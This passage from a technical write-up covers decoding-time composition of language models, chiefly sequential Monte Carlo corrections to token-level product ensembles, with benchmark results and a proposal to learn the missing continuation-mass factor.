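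On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.8 percent with low temperature, 70.6 percent with the Metropolis–Hastings sampler that rewrites drafts, and 71.5 percent with Power-SMC. These methods took 1.24, 28.3 and 1.61 times as long as ordinary sampling, respectively. Power-SMC's correction therefore added nearly nine points over low temperature and took about 30 percent longer. The specialists gained about one point on easier problems, which fits the much smaller variation in ρ expected when mixing related models.

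### Ensembles of prompts and model families

Chan and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo to combine models for a different purpose. Each ensemble is either one model under two prompts or two models from different families under one prompt. The members do the same task and have no opposing rewards, so their outputs may differ mainly in format and in the answer given. When the tokenizers differ, the algorithm works on bytes instead of tokens.

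The most direct test of the correction is a word-sorting task with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The two prompts alone scored 26.2 and 25.7 percent. Their token-level product scored 26.2 ± 1.6, and sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles scored 28.5 ± 1.1. These 95 percent confidence intervals, computed over five random seeds, overlap slightly.

Some of the product's 2.3-point gain may be an artifact of the small number of particles or of the sample of 100 test items. In the same experiment, Chan and colleagues also tested the plain average of the two prompts' response probabilities. The accuracy of this average, computed exactly, must equal the average accuracy of the prompts, about 26.0 percent. With ten particles it came out at 27.3 ± 1.0, which is 1.3 points too high in a case where no improvement is possible.

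Across tasks, the accuracy of product ensembles tended to rise over the first few particles and level off by ten. The next table shows the result for the better single prompt before each arrow and the result for the ten-particle product ensemble after it. Each change reflects both multiplying two prompts and correcting the product.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
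| Text-to-SQL | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
| JSON from a schema | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| GSM8K | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

On MMLU, no product ensemble beat the better of the two prompts. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining prompts helps most on items where both succeed some of the time, and less where one already succeeds or both fail. A correction would also change little on such a test, because the model copies out one of four given answers. After the first few words, both prompts will usually agree on the rest, so the continuation masses stay near 1.

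To see whether a better approximation helps, Chan and colleagues compared accuracy with log Ẑ, the logarithm of the average final weight. Its expected value is at most log Z(x) minus the KL divergence between the algorithm's output and the mixture, so for a given prompt a higher value indicates a closer approximation. The correlation with accuracy was mostly positive and significant for ensembles that take the product or minimum of the members' probabilities, but weak and mostly negative for those that take the average or maximum. So moving toward the sequence-level target helps when the target favors sequences that all members consider likely, at least on tasks with a right answer. Because the data include runs with very few particles, the correlation doesn't imply that accuracy keeps improving beyond ten particles.

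In ensembles that take the minimum, turning off the resampling step changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Without resampling, the algorithm generates ten complete responses and weights them, as importance resampling does. On tasks with short outputs, nearly all the benefit comes from the weights.

The running times are less favorable than those of Kurennoy and colleagues. On the JSON task, one Llama response took 0.33 seconds with the model alone, 1.93 seconds with the token-level product, 4.62 seconds with ten particles and 19.5 seconds with 75. Byte-level ensembles took 76 to 155 seconds with ten particles, which is too slow for interactive use.

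### Learning the missing factor

Instead of generating extra candidates, a developer could train a network to predict the factor that the token-level product omits. The exact rule for the next token is

p(v | h) ∝ exp( Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(v | h) + log M(hv) )

so the decoder would add a prediction of log M(hv) to each averaged logit and sample as usual.

The prediction need not be perfect. Let F(h) be any positive estimate of M(h), with F = 1 for finished responses. Kurennoy and colleagues show that a decoder that samples from G(v | h) · F(hv) can still correct itself if it records

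Σ_v G(v | h) · F(hv) / F(h)

in place of z(h). When F equals M, this number is 1 at every prefix and no correction remains to be made. When F is only close, the recorded numbers vary less than the original normalizers, and a few candidates may be enough. A bad estimate can put the decoder further from the mixture than the token-level product was, but Metropolis–Hastings will still move it back toward the mixture.

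Ordinary generation could supply the training data. As shown earlier, M(h) is the expected product of the local normalizers from h to the end of the response, over completions sampled from the token-level product. Each prefix of a recorded response therefore has an unbiased but noisy estimate of its continuation mass, without any reward labels. The network has to predict the average of these products, because the average of their logarithms underestimates log M. At the prompt of the four-response example, log M is −0.288, but the average of log ρ is −0.319. For long responses, a few completions that rarely appear in the data may determine the average, as with importance weights.

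The correction could add little computation during decoding, since a network with one output per vocabulary entry would score all candidate tokens in a single pass, much like another specialist. The larger drawback is reduced flexibility. Decoding-time composition is attractive mainly because developers can replace a specialist without further training, but the continuation mass depends on the chosen specialists and their weights, so the network would need more training after each replacement.

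For small disagreements there is a way to reuse the training across all weights. The variance formula for log M rearranges into a sum over pairs of specialists:

log M(h) ≈ −(1/(2β²)) · Σ_{i<j} wᵢwⱼ · Var[rᵢ − rⱼ]

Because the variances do not depend on the weights, a developer could learn one function for each pair of specialists and combine them for any choice of weights. But twenty specialists would require 190 functions. The approximation also becomes unreliable when disagreements are large, which is when the correction matters most.

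Related methods solve somewhat different problems. Hunt and colleagues learned exactly this term for simulated robots, where responses are sequences of movements. Chan and colleagues describe work by Zhao and colleagues (2024) that trained functions like F to steer a single language model's particles toward high-scoring completions. Ji and colleagues avoid training by estimating the factor from sample continuations, but in Azizi and colleagues' comparison, their method takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling.

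*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a learned correction for several objectives. It trains a value model for each objective, merges their parameters according to the user's preferences, and uses the merged value model to adjust the logits of a merged base model. The paper reports better trade-offs between rewards than earlier methods. But the weighted average of separate soft values differs from the soft value of the combined reward by exactly β log M(h). To the extent that merging parameters averages the value models' predictions, the merged value model omits the same factor as the token-level product.
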